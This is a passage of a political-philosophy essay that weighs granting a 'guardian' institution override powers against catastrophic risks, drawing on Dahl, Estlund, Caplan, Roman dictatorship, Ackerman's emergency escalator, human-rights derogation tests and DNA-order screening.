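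Dahl began with five questions that anyone in charge of nuclear weapons has to answer:

1. Is nuclear war ever morally justifiable? President Eisenhower wrote in 1956 that war would soon mean destroying the enemy and committing suicide. In a pastoral letter of 1983, America's Catholic bishops could see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war.
2. Is it permissible to threaten such a war in order to prevent it? Deterrence always carries some risk of war. Disarming alone might also risk war, or lead to permanent Soviet domination.
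3. When, if ever, should a country use the weapons? If Soviet missiles were already on their way, a thoughtful person would ask what firing back was for. The bishops condemned retaliation against enemy cities even after an attack on American ones.
4. Which targets are permissible? Strategists distinguish military targets from cities, but a German defense ministry war game in 1962 produced 10 to 15 million imaginary deaths even though every target was military.
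5. When would it be right to surrender? A social scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American defense research institute, found that even the question of how to end a war was taboo.

A physicist can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, and a general can say how long a missile takes to arrive, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether a country may risk millions of innocent lives to stay independent. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made American nuclear policy had any special moral competence, and he suspected that their specialization might even dull their moral sense.

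An admirer of Plato would reply that these officials were never true guardians, and that a proper education would combine moral understanding with technical knowledge. Dahl doubted that anyone could provide that education. People become experts by concentrating on one subject and neglecting others, and no single science covers both the ends and the means of policy. He suggested that anyone who claims to have mastered such a science should state their policies in a dozen areas and have specialists in each area examine the answers.

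Technical advice also depends on assumptions that are not technical, such as how likely things are to go wrong. When the United States decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and the Pentagon later proposed that both sides go back to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning center of the North American air defense command had no reliable emergency power supply. Dahl also cites the official who looked after the "Football", the briefcase containing the president's nuclear launch codes. The official recalled that no president he served had kept up with its changing contents, and that none could have opened it himself.

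Even perfect technical knowledge would not settle which risks to take. Dahl imagines a strategy that has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if it failed, the war would kill virtually every American. A second strategy is less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill only about a quarter of the population. Suppose the chance of war is 10 percent under the first strategy and 30 percent under the second. The expected toll is then 10 percent of the population under the first and 7.5 percent under the second, so the second saves more lives on average but makes war three times as likely. An expert might supply the percentages, but people would still have to decide whether they cared more about the average toll, the chance of any war, or the survival of the nation.

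Experts are not reliably consistent in choices about risks to life. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Most preferred a program that would certainly save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the psychologists described the same options as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, most preferred the gamble. Dahl reports that sophisticated respondents reversed their preferences as often as naive ones.

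All this shows that experts have no moral advantage over other citizens, but it does not show that other citizens would decide better. The argument is also stronger against a general ruler than against an institution with one narrow task. Nearly everyone agrees that a company should not sell smallpox DNA to a stranger, so a technician who blocks the sale needs no special wisdom. But someone also has to decide how many harmless customers the company may turn away for each dangerous one it catches. That depends on whose losses matter more, and biologists have no better claim to judge that than the customers or the people the screening protects.

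### Virtue, and authority that nobody can take back

The guardians' knowledge would be of little use if they pursued their own interests. Dahl grants that officials in a democracy can abuse their powers, but he considers this a different and smaller problem. American officials in charge of nuclear weapons are subject to at least some political control and grew up in a culture that values democracy. Under guardianship, the people could regain their authority only through revolution.

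In arguing against guardianship, Dahl cites Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt, and Mill's claim that people are safe from harm by others only to the extent that they can protect themselves. He treats both as practical wisdom rather than scientific laws. He also observes that powerful rulers receive distorted reports, so even a guardian with good judgment could end up acting on false information. He adds that nobody has found a satisfactory way to select and train guardians or to remove those who turn out badly.

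Voters can lose control of a decision without a coup. Sterre van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), points to countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. In the 1980s, the weapons on Dutch territory were secretly replaced, despite overwhelming public opposition and the largest protests in the country's history. Van Buuren argues that even if such a country chose its ally's protection democratically, it has given up control over the weapons and cannot now take it back. This seems too strong, because a country can leave an alliance, whereas Plato's citizens could not dismiss their rulers. Still, the Dutch could have regained control only by giving up the protection too, and a population that depends on a guardian to survive would face the same choice.

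Dahl compares democracy with guardianship at their worst and at their best. He considers a bad democracy a misfortune for its people but a bad authoritarian regime abominable, so anyone who wants to avoid the worst outcome should choose democracy. He also prefers democracy at its best, because everyone shares in making the laws, a freedom that even ideal guardians would keep for themselves. He adds that a people learns from its mistakes. This reason does not apply to extinction, which leaves nobody to learn, and it is much weaker for any disaster that a society could not recover from.

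### Being right and being entitled to rule

Mill's chapter on free discussion in *On Liberty* offers another reason to distrust guardians. He argues that anyone who silences an opinion because it is false assumes that they cannot be mistaken. Mill accepts that fallibility is no reason to do nothing, since governments have to levy taxes and fight wars on judgments that could be wrong. He thinks people may act on an opinion that has survived every attempt to refute it, but they may not assume that it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it.

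This leaves room for a fallible institution to override a choice, as long as others can examine its reasons and prove it wrong. A guardian against dangerous inventions would often struggle to meet that condition because, like Szilard in Bostrom's story, it might be unable to explain the danger without spreading the secret. It could show the evidence to independent reviewers sworn to secrecy, which would be better than no review, but the reviewers would be few, and somebody would have to choose them.

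The philosopher David Estlund concedes more to guardians than Dahl or Mill do. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. He denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule, and calls the inference the *expert/boss fallacy*. A doctor may know what a patient should eat without having the right to lock the patient's refrigerator. On Estlund's view, political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. Even a seemingly neutral qualification, such as a good education, might give power to people who share an undetected bias.

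Jason Brennan, an American political philosopher, replies in *Against Democracy* (2016) that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others, though he does not claim that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. In his view, citizens can fairly object to an electorate that makes serious decisions about their lives in ignorance, just as a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence. He suggests experimenting with arrangements such as extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge, or a council of well-informed citizens that can veto laws.

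Brennan's reply shows that voters have no automatic claim to every decision. But his standard applies to guardians too, and they would have trouble showing that they meet it. A judge can check a jury's verdict against the evidence, but guardians have no record of preventing the end of civilization that anyone could check. If a guardian blocks a thousand projects and no catastrophe follows, that doesn't show whether any of the projects would have caused one.

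Estlund's own theory gives more support to a guardian in an emergency. In one of his examples, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger cannot escape the duty by rejecting her authority, because rejecting it would be wrong. A government facing an outbreak could claim authority on similar grounds. But the attendant's authority ends when the rescue does, and a guardian against technologies that nobody has invented yet could not say when its work would end.

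### The surrender argument

A capable and honest guardian would answer many of these objections. It would not remove the danger of surrendering default authority, because nobody can vouch for the guardian's successors. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When authority is dispersed among many people, companies and states, others can notice and correct a mistake.
2. A guardian strong enough to prevent every catastrophe can also stop people from refusing its orders, leaving its territory or overthrowing it.
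3. Any guardian can make a grave mistake or fall under the control of people with other aims.
4. A single failure by such a guardian may therefore be permanent.

The conclusion is that the risk exists. Its size depends on how far each premise holds.

### Whether dispersed authority corrects mistakes

If one country wrongly bans a medicine, patients elsewhere take it, and the results reveal the mistake. If a guardian with worldwide power made the same error, there would be no other country to compare with. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) adds that diverse groups often judge better. It cites a theoretical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers beats a more uniform group whose members are individually more able. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has disputed how far this result applies to real groups. The paper also cites evidence that democracies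 prevent famines and make war less likely, though the same evidence does not show that they prevent malnutrition.

Supporters of a guardian can fairly answer that individuals are fallible too, and dispersed authority gives more of them a chance to make the fatal mistake. Suppose that 100 laboratories could each run an experiment that would destroy civilization, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A single guardian with a 5 percent chance of the same error would be much safer, even though its judgment is worse than any one laboratory's. The case for dispersing authority therefore holds for mistakes that people survive and can see, but fails when the first mistake is fatal.

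Some defenders of rapid technological progress think that dispersed inventors can deal with the fatal cases too. Cheap vaccines could defeat an engineered virus without any surveillance, and more inventors working at once might find such antidotes sooner. But working in parallel may help only a little. If people discover 100 inventions one at a time in random order, and one is a black ball and another is its antidote, the antidote comes first half the time. If they discover ten at a time, there is a 9 in 99 chance that both arrive in the same batch, which raises the chance of having the antidote in time from 50 percent to only about 54.5 percent. Speed helps more if civilization can survive for a while without the antidote, because faster research shortens the wait.

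Even this calculation is optimistic, because it counts an antidote as in use once it is discovered. One person might release a virus within days, while a vaccine would have to reach people worldwide. Letting many people invent independently is still valuable, because a guardian that banned whole fields of research could also stop anyone from developing the antidote.

### Refusal, exit and revolt

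Most governments need many people to cooperate, which gives those people some power to stop them. Van Buuren gives the example of conventional war, which needs soldiers and factory workers, who can dodge the draft, disrupt production or fight badly. A nuclear war needs very few participants and could be over before anyone else had a chance to refuse. A guardian would likewise be harder to resist if it needed few willing helpers, and AI systems could reduce the number it needs.

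The surveillance a guardian would need to prevent catastrophe would also make revolt difficult. To stop a lone attacker with an easily made weapon, its police would have to detect a plot involving one person and a few household objects. Police who could reliably do that would have little trouble catching revolutionaries, because a revolution takes many people, who have to find one another, talk and prepare. The guardian might choose not to look for them, but the population would depend on that choice, which is the danger behind Bostrom's phrase "turnkey totalitarianism".

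Past tyrannies have fallen, which is the usual reply, but the economist Bryan Caplan considers in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) how a future one might last. He had given part of his reasoning in a 2005 post on the economics site Econlib, where he identified succession as the key to a regime's survival. A totalitarian state needs new leaders who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose those future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this dilemma. Caplan therefore considered movement toward world government the main political danger, and any technology that solved the succession problem the main technological one.

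In a passage of the chapter that he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries never fell, and at 25 percent if it fell to one.

Caplan admitted that these figures involve guesswork, and he had no model for calculating them. The gap between them matters more than their exact values. He thought a world with a single government would be 250 times as likely to end in lasting totalitarianism as one that kept all its independent countries. Even so, he put the chance under a single government at 25 percent, so he thought such a world would probably avoid it. His definition is also strict enough to exclude a tyranny that lasted 500 years.

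The premise about refusal, exit and revolt applies only to a guardian with very broad powers. A rule requiring DNA companies to screen orders leaves citizens free to protest, emigrate and vote out the government that made it. Opponents of universal surveillance cannot use the surrender argument against such a rule unless they can show how it would lead to much broader powers.

### Error and capture

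Even guardians who are not tyrants make mistakes. Governments subsidize farming and fossil fuels despite the damage, largely because a few people gain a great deal while everyone else loses a little. A world government would face the same pressure, and because more people would share the cost, fewer would notice it. Giving its rulers the power to prevent a catastrophe would not guarantee that they used it for that purpose.

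A guardian might also fail to see the danger coming. A reader's review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which includes Caplan's chapter, highlights his claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously. Dahl's point about distorted reports helps explain why they would foresee less. Supporters of an override could use the regimes' advantage in handling disasters to argue for dividing the work, with a free society discovering dangers and a forceful institution dealing with them. That would work only as long as the institution tolerated people who said it was wrong.

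Even a very small yearly chance of capture adds up to a large one over a long enough period. If the yearly chance is a constant *c*, the chance that a guardian escapes capture for *T* years is (1 − *c*)*ᵀ*. If *c* is one in 1,000, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37 percent. To keep the thousand-year risk of capture below 5 percent, *c* would have to be below about one in 20,000. The same arithmetic applies to a world with no guardian, where a small yearly chance of extinction also adds up.

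Capture does the most damage when nobody can reverse it. If an industry captures a regulator, voters may put up with some years of bad rules before a new government replaces the regulator's leaders. But a faction that captures an institution with worldwide police powers may start by arresting the people who would have replaced the institution's leaders.

### The danger in the response

Cremer and Kemp use the term *response risk* for the harm that can come from trying to prevent some other harm, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change counts as part of climate risk. One of their examples is cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Even if the particles did no catastrophic harm themselves, a war or another disaster could stop the spraying for a long time. The warming they had masked would then return quickly, and the world would be less prepared for it.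 A population that had let its own institutions weaken while a guardian protected it could be similarly exposed if the guardian failed.

Governments tend to tighten their control when they feel threatened, which Cremer and Kemp call the *Stomp Reflex*. They worry that fear of human extinction would be the perfect excuse for doing this. They also doubt that mass surveillance would work, saying there is little or no evidence that it has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The organizations most likely to create dangerous technologies, such as armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states, are often the ones that run the surveillance.

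They describe worldwide surveillance as Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his qualified support for it. But their concern about how others might use his paper does not depend on this reading, because a ruler who wanted more power could cite its policy recommendations and leave out the qualifications.

Cremer and Kemp would rather governments stopped dangerous technologies from being developed, which Bostrom considers unrealistic. They give weather warfare as an example of successful restraint. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed the research. The example shows that states can give up a military technology, but it is weak evidence that restraint would work for a weapon that individuals could make at home, because only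 a government could have carried out these operations.

They also see democracy as a safeguard against extreme responses, because voters are unlikely to accept a policy that could kill a large share of them. This is plausible when voters know about the danger and would suffer from it themselves. Democracy offers less protection to people in other countries, or to a minority at home that the majority is willing to sacrifice.

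Supporters of a strong guardian can answer that extinction is also permanent. On permanence alone, they have the stronger argument, because people living under a tyranny might one day regain their freedom. But a guardian would not eliminate the risk of extinction and could add to it, so people who gave up their freedom to survive could lose both. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal. Its rulers would also have reasons to develop new weapons in case of rebellion, and to stop anyone else from building defenses against them.

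### When there is no time to ask

Some decisions seem to leave no time for consultation. Nuclear retaliation is the standard example, because a missile can arrive within minutes of its detection. Available information suggests that every nuclear-armed state leaves the launch decision to its executive, generally to one person. The scholar Elaine Scarry calls this a "thermonuclear monarchy". Van Buuren examines how much of this arrangement the weapons require.

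Using nuclear weapons first is rarely so urgent that a president must decide alone. In 1985, the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. A president could consult a small group of legislators or judges in that time. Retaliation is urgent only if a country has to fire before the enemy's missiles land. Submarines can survive an attack and fire days or months later, and van Buuren notes that India has adopted a strategy of delayed retaliation.

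The main remaining reason to hurry is that an attack might kill everyone with the authority to respond. A government can prepare for this by delegating the decision in advance. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, while France appears to have arranged to pass the power to an unelected official whose identity is secret. Van Buuren finds it paradoxical that a democracy can keep the decision with an elected leader only by making it before that leader dies, which leaves no time to consult anyone else.

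Secrecy limits public control even when there is plenty of time. A leader who would never use nuclear weapons has to sound willing to use them, so voters who favor deterrence but oppose any actual use cannot tell which candidate agrees with them. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, and by then the officials responsible have usually left office. Van Buuren argues that governments could loosen many of these limits if they accepted less certainty that deterrence would work. This would be risky, because a government that guesses wrong about deterrence may not survive to change its policy.

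Her analysis suggests a test for other claims that there is no time to ask the public. Even if a decision has to be quick, the public can usually debate beforehand who will make it and under what rules. Bostrom fears that governments may have only days to react to a dangerous discovery, but they have years to ask voters what powers they should have when it comes. Van Buuren concludes, however, that nuclear war itself will always escape democratic control, because the public cannot call back the missiles and may not survive to hold anyone responsible. Most of the people who would suffer from such a war also live in countries with no say in whether it starts.

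## The case for override within enforceable limits

Much of the case against guardians concerns rulers whom nobody can dismiss. So some writers think a society can give an institution drastic powers if other people decide when it gets them, check how it uses them, and can take them back. The Roman Republic worked this way for about three hundred years.

### The Roman dictatorship

Rome ordinarily divided power between two consuls, who headed the government for a single year and could veto each other. This guarded against a new king but made it hard to act quickly when an enemy army approached. In a crisis, the Senate would therefore advise the consuls to appoint a *dictator*, a single official who took charge until the danger had passed. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022) explains in *Collections* that the consuls either agreed on a name or drew lots to decide which of them would choose.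 The one who chose could pick anyone except himself.

Each dictator had a stated task, usually a war but sometimes an election or a religious rite, and stepped down when he had finished it or after six months at the latest. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), traces the six months to the early Romans' habit of fighting only in summer. He also describes Lucius Manlius Imperiosus, whom the Romans made dictator in 363 BC to hammer in a sacred nail, a rite meant to end a plague. Manlius decided that he had been appointed to lead an army, and the tribunes, who protected the common people, forced him to resign.

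Devereaux counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, and none of the dictators seized the state. The evidence for the earliest cases is less reliable because Roman historians wrote them down long afterward, and some modern scholars doubt that six months was a strict limit. Still, most dictators seem to have given up their powers quickly. Cincinnatus, the most famous of them, reportedly did so after fifteen days.

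Historians explain this restraint in different ways. Rossiter thought the dictator had nearly absolute power and held back because Romans regarded the office as a sacred trust. Devereaux thinks the dictator lacked the means to take over. The other officials stayed in their posts, he could not make laws alone, and his soldiers were citizens who would have had to abolish their own voting assemblies. If Devereaux is right, the Roman example is less encouraging for anyone designing a modern guardian, because a surveillance system that can find a lone bomb-maker would give its operators the means that Roman dictators lacked.

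Rome then went more than a century without a dictator. In 82 BC, the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla captured the city. One consul was dead and the other had fled, so the Senate named a caretaker whose only job was to hold elections. Sulla made the caretaker propose a law appointing Sulla dictator instead, and the assembly passed it while Sulla's troops were killing thousands of his opponents. His task was to reform the constitution, which no earlier dictator had had the power to do, and his term had no time limit.

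Sulla did eventually resign. Vervaet (2018), in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, argues that the way he did so set a precedent that the future emperor Augustus noticed. Julius Caesar took the title several times from 49 BC onward. The last time he took it for life, and assassins killed him within weeks. Devereaux considers the dictatorship of Sulla and Caesar a new office with an old name. On that view, the original dictatorship was not to blame for what they did, but its rules had not stopped a man with a loyal army from ignoring them.

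### Rossiter's conditions

Rossiter compared Rome with Germany's Weimar Republic, France, Britain and the United States. He concluded that no democracy could survive a grave crisis without temporarily concentrating power, an arrangement he called *constitutional dictatorship*. Levinson and Balkin, in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, define it as a system that lets a person or institution make and apply binding rules without timely legal checks. Because few checks operate during the emergency, much depends on what happens before and after it. Rossiter set eleven conditions:

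1. A government resorts to emergency power only when it is necessary to preserve the state and its constitution.
2. The people who will hold the power do not make the decision to create it.
3. The government provides for its end at the start.
4. Every use of the power has a basis in law.
5. Officials restrict rights and change procedures no more than the crisis demands.
6. Emergency measures are not permanent.
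7. Those in charge represent every part of the public that supports the constitution.
8. Officials answer afterward for what they did.
9. The people who hold the power do not decide when it ends.
10. It ends when the crisis does.
11. The country then returns as nearly as possible to its earlier form of government.

Rossiter did not insist on all of these conditions. He admitted that Abraham Lincoln, whom he considered the greatest constitutional dictator, had appointed himself, and he wanted the American president to keep an undefined emergency power for extreme cases. They are therefore closer to standards for judging a government than to rules that can stop it.

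Weimar Germany shows what can happen when a legal check does not work in practice. Article 48 of its constitution let the president take "the measures necessary" to restore order and suspend seven basic rights. The parliament, the Reichstag, never passed the law that was supposed to settle the details, and governments used the article more than 250 times in about thirteen years. The Reichstag could demand that the president revoke the measures, but he could dissolve the Reichstag. William Quirk, who introduced a 2002 edition of Rossiter's book, calls this a fatal drafting mistake, though he doubts that better drafting alone would have saved German democracy.

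Quirk also points out that most of the conditions assume the emergency will end. He was writing about the war on terrorism, but the difficulty is greater for an institution guarding against inventions nobody has made yet.

### Votes that get harder to win

A *sunset clause* ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. This forces a legislature to reconsider the power, but renewal can become routine. Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its founding. Its parliament can extend the emergency by simple majority for up to a year at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions.

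In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes a *supermajoritarian escalator*, which makes each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. The president or prime minister could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet and vote.

| Period | Support needed to continue | Opponents who can end it, out of 100 legislators voting |
|---|---|---|
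| First week, or two if the legislature is not in session | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 31 |
| Each later renewal | 80 percent | 21 |

About six or seven months into the emergency, one more than a fifth of the legislators could end it. Ackerman expects a president who knows this to use the power more gently from the start, because he will soon need the votes of people who distrust him. Legislators who care about civil liberties could support the emergency right after an attack and oppose it later without seeming indifferent to the danger.

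This works only if enough legislators are willing to vote no. Ackerman cites a scorecard by the American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, covering fifteen House votes around the time of the September 11 attacks. In those votes, 115 members sided with the group at least 80 percent of the time. If all 435 members voted, 88 opponents could block an 80 percent majority. The House therefore had enough potential opponents, but votes on ordinary bills are an imperfect guide to how frightened legislators would behave.

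Ackerman would also have the state pay innocent people for time spent in detention, and have judges protect detainees from mistreatment and enforce the voting rules. He does not want judges to manage the crisis on their own. The Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from their homes during the Second World War and had not formally overruled that decision when he wrote.

### The legal tests

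Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) lets a state suspend, or *derogate* from, some of its obligations during a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency, tell the other parties to the treaty which obligations it is suspending and why, and do no more than the situation strictly requires. Even then, it may not torture or enslave anyone, take life arbitrarily, punish acts that were legal when people committed them, jail people merely for being unable to fulfill a contract, deny that someone is a person before the law, or suspend freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

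In 1984, legal experts meeting in Siracusa, Sicily, spelled out how states should apply these rules. Their *Siracusa Principles* are not binding, but human rights lawyers often rely on them. The principles also cover ordinary *limitations*, which restrict a right for a reason such as public health and don't require an emergency. The state must show that a limitation is lawful, meets a pressing need, is proportionate to its aim, and restricts people no more than that aim requires.

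The treaty's tests are a useful standard for a law that requires DNA companies to screen their orders, even though the treaty binds states rather than companies and contains no right to buy DNA.

| Test | What it asks | How the DNA company fares |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Is there a clear, public law, with a remedy for people whom officials treat wrongly? | A statute with an appeals process would pass. A customer whom a company refuses on its own initiative may have nowhere to appeal. |
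| Necessity | Does the restriction answer a pressing need? | Yes, for sequences that could help someone start an epidemic. The case weakens as the company adds sequences used mainly in ordinary research. |
| Proportionality | Does the danger justify the burden? | Yes, if honest customers usually wait an hour. Not if they routinely lose months of work. |
| Least restrictive means | Would something milder do the job? | A register of buyers is milder but helps mainly after an attack. Banning all sales would fail, because screening is milder. |
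| Time limits | Does the measure end when the need does? | Screening is not an emergency measure, so it needs regular review rather than a fixed end. Each entry on the list of dangerous sequences could lapse unless biologists renewed it. |
| Rights that may never be suspended | Does it touch any of them? | Refusing a sale normally touches none. Refusing customers because of their religion would be discrimination. |

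Legality is the hardest of these for the company to meet. A refused customer needs to know the reason to challenge it, but an attacker could use a detailed explanation to disguise the next order. An independent reviewer with access to the list could hear the appeal without revealing what is on it.

Bostrom's plan to monitor everyone is much harder to justify. A state may suspend the right to privacy in a real emergency, so heavy surveillance could be lawful then. But the *Siracusa Principles* rule out emergency measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". A state could not impose universal monitoring just because someone might one day invent a bomb that is easy to make. It would have to defend the monitoring as an ordinary limitation on privacy, and show that no milder measure would work against a weapon that does not yet exist.

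### Whose reasons an authority serves

These tests restrain an authority but do not explain why anyone should obey it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's job is to serve the people it governs, and that its orders should rest on reasons that already apply to those people. In his view, an order is normally binding if a person would act on those reasons better by following it than by deciding alone. Raz later stated a second condition, that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself.

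Raz compares an authority to an arbitrator. Two people who bring a dispute to an arbitrator should treat the decision as replacing their own judgment, because asking would be pointless if each of them weighed the whole case again afterward. Raz's test depends on the reasons that apply to a person, which can differ from what that person wants. Someone planning a massacre has an overwhelming reason not to carry it out, so an order that stops him can pass the test even though he hates it.

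The case for screening DNA orders holds for most customers. A graduate student ordering a gene may have no idea that part of it resembles a dangerous virus, and a specialist with a good database can find out. Making this judgment herself also matters little to her life. An expert virologist may know more about her own order than the company does, but she cannot check everyone else's, so she too has reason to accept a rule that works only if everybody follows it.

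Quarantine during an epidemic passes Raz's test for similar reasons, as long as officials know more about the contagion than the traveler does. An order to marry a particular person fails even if the official would choose well, because people have good reason to make that choice themselves. Orders about religion and voting fail for the same reason. A guardian with authority over everything also fails, since Raz thought authority had to be justified matter by matter and person by person, and no institution knows better than everyone about everything.

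Bostrom's Panopticon would be only partly justified. If a bomb that could cause a catastrophe were easy to build, an order not to build one would be justified, and most people would have reason to accept some inspection. That does not justify constant recording, which would also expose people's friendships, illnesses and political plans to an institution whose judgment about these matters is no better than their own.

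A superb guardian whom nobody could remove might pass Raz's test on one narrow subject today and fail it tomorrow, and the people under it might not be able to tell. The test also faces David Estlund's objection that knowing better than someone does not by itself give anyone the right to be their boss. The rules about who starts, checks and ends an override therefore address problems that Raz's account leaves unsolved.

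### Surveillance that needs several keys

One way to give outsiders control over a monitoring system is *structured transparency*, which Bostrom suggests. The system works only if several independent parties give permission, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues developed the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), aiming to let people use information for an agreed purpose and no other. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog can show a guard which suitcase is dangerous without revealing what is in the others.

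Cryptographers can divide the key to a set of recordings so that no single person can open them. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each custodian holds one other point on the line. Any two custodians can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Using a suitable curve instead of a line raises the number of custodians needed to three or more.

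Requiring more custodians to agree reduces the risk of abuse but increases the risk of delay. Suppose five custodians each hold a share and any three can open the recordings. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 percent. Requiring all five shares would cut the chance that corrupt custodians could open the recordings to one in 100,000. But if each custodian also had a 10 percent chance of being unreachable, officials couldn't open the recordings 41 percent of the time.

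SecureDNA, a nonprofit foundation, already uses a related method to screen DNA orders. Its software compares encrypted fragments of an order with an encrypted list of hazards, so the foundation does not see the customer's design and the customer does not see the list. Screening orders is easier than monitoring a population because an order is already a string of letters and the software checks it for specific hazards.

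Dividing a key also does nothing if one government appoints all the custodians, threatens them, or installs a second set of cameras without the encryption. Custodians can't easily judge a warning when all they see is that the software has raised one. Structured transparency can prevent one office from quietly misusing a system, but it is much less useful against a government that has decided to misuse it openly.

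### Schmitt's objection

In *Dictatorship*, the German jurist Carl Schmitt (1926) notes that since the French Revolution "dictatorship" has meant an exceptional suspension of legal barriers, above all of the separation of powers. He had gone further in 1922, writing that "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." No law can describe every emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide when one exists and what it requires. In Schmitt's view, that person stands above the rules, and talk of limits only hides this. He later joined the Nazi Party, but his objection needs an answer whatever his motives.

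Part of the answer is that "he who decides" need not be one person. In Rome, the Senate called for a dictator, and a consul appointed someone else to the office. Under Ackerman's plan, the executive declares the emergency, but after at most two weeks it continues only if the legislature approves. Each body may judge wrongly, but none can both declare an exception and benefit from it indefinitely. Article 48 fits Schmitt's description much better, because the president and his cabinet decided what counted as a threat to public order and then used the emergency powers themselves.

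Ackerman also rejects the assumption that every emergency threatens the state's existence. He thinks terrorist attacks like those of September 11 do not, at least in established democracies. Emergency powers after such an attack are meant to reassure the public and prevent a second strike, and a government can do that for a few months without putting itself above the constitution. This reply is persuasive about terrorism, but it does not apply to an institution guarding against the end of civilization, because that danger does threaten the state's existence.

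The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet accept more of Schmitt's premise. They suggest that officials who must break the law in an emergency might do better to admit it openly and let the public forgive or punish them. That would avoid setting legal precedents that outlast the danger. Ackerman replies that officials who have come to see lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up more panic and never return to the law. A guardian that controlled the police could also ensure that the public forgave it.

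Schmitt is right that a written limit cannot enforce itself. If a guardian ignores the vote that ends its powers, somebody has to withhold money, refuse orders or arrest its leaders. Limits can be enforced when the people who enforce them control something the guardian needs. Roman dictators depended on the Senate for funds, and the tribunes could make Manlius resign because he had no force of his own to resist them.

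### Too slow or too weak

Supporters of a strong guardian worry instead that the limits that make an institution safe may also make it useless against the dangers that justified it. In 217 BC, for example, during the war against Hannibal, the Romans weakened the dictator Quintus Fabius Maximus by forcing a lieutenant on him and later giving that lieutenant equal powers. Fabius soon had to rescue the lieutenant from a trap. Rome then abandoned Fabius's cautious strategy and suffered a disastrous defeat at Cannae the next year.

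Rossiter thought that the checks Romans gradually added, including a right of appeal and the tribunes' veto, helped make the dictatorship ineffective. By then Rome was also fighting distant wars, where a commander limited to six months was of little use. When unrest returned to the city in the late second century BC, the Senate turned to the consuls instead of reviving the dictatorship. It told them to see that the state came to no harm, and set no deadline. If limits make a lawful power too weak, officials may turn to one with fewer limits.

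Delay is the easier part of the complaint to answer. A legislature can authorize certain actions in advance and review them afterward. Ackerman, for example, would give the executive a week or two to act before review. A DNA company can hold a suspicious order immediately and let the customer appeal the next day. Custodians of a divided key can stay on call, as doctors do. Review after the fact is less useful when the action is irreversible, so destroying a laboratory needs more approvals than delaying a shipment.

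Permanent dangers are a harder problem. Bostrom notes that civilization stays vulnerable forever if nobody can develop protection against a black ball and people do not lose the technology. A power that lapses is poorly suited to such a danger. Under the escalator, 21 legislators out of 100 could end the monitoring while anyone could still build the bomb. Even if each renewal had a 99 percent chance of passing, a power that needed renewal every two months would have only about a 5 percent chance of lasting fifty years.

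One solution is to treat permanent dangers differently from emergencies. A country can regulate poisons, explosives and DNA under ordinary laws that stay in force until the legislature repeals them, and limit sunset clauses to exceptional powers, such as detention without the usual evidence. Most of the narrow measures Bostrom recommends would fit this arrangement.

It would not cover his worst case, in which safety requires watching everyone and one lapse could be fatal. If the public can end the power, it may end at the wrong time, and if the public cannot, the result is what Dahl called guardianship. Ackerman designed his plan for occasional attacks on societies that survive them, and warned that if the attacks came too often, no legal structure would save civil liberties.

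## How to weigh the two risks

No arrangement removes both the risk of catastrophe and the risk of the institution being captured, so anyone deciding whether to accept an override has to compare the two. The comparison takes only simple algebra, but nobody knows most of the numbers.

### The calculation

Suppose a government is considering a single override. Let

- *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without the override,
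- *r* the share of that chance that the override would remove,
- *L* the loss from the catastrophe,
- *q* the chance of permanent capture that the override would add,
- *M* the loss from permanent capture, and
- *c* the certain costs, such as salaries, delays and lost privacy.

The override lowers the expected loss if

*r* × *p* × *L* > *q* × *M* + *c*.

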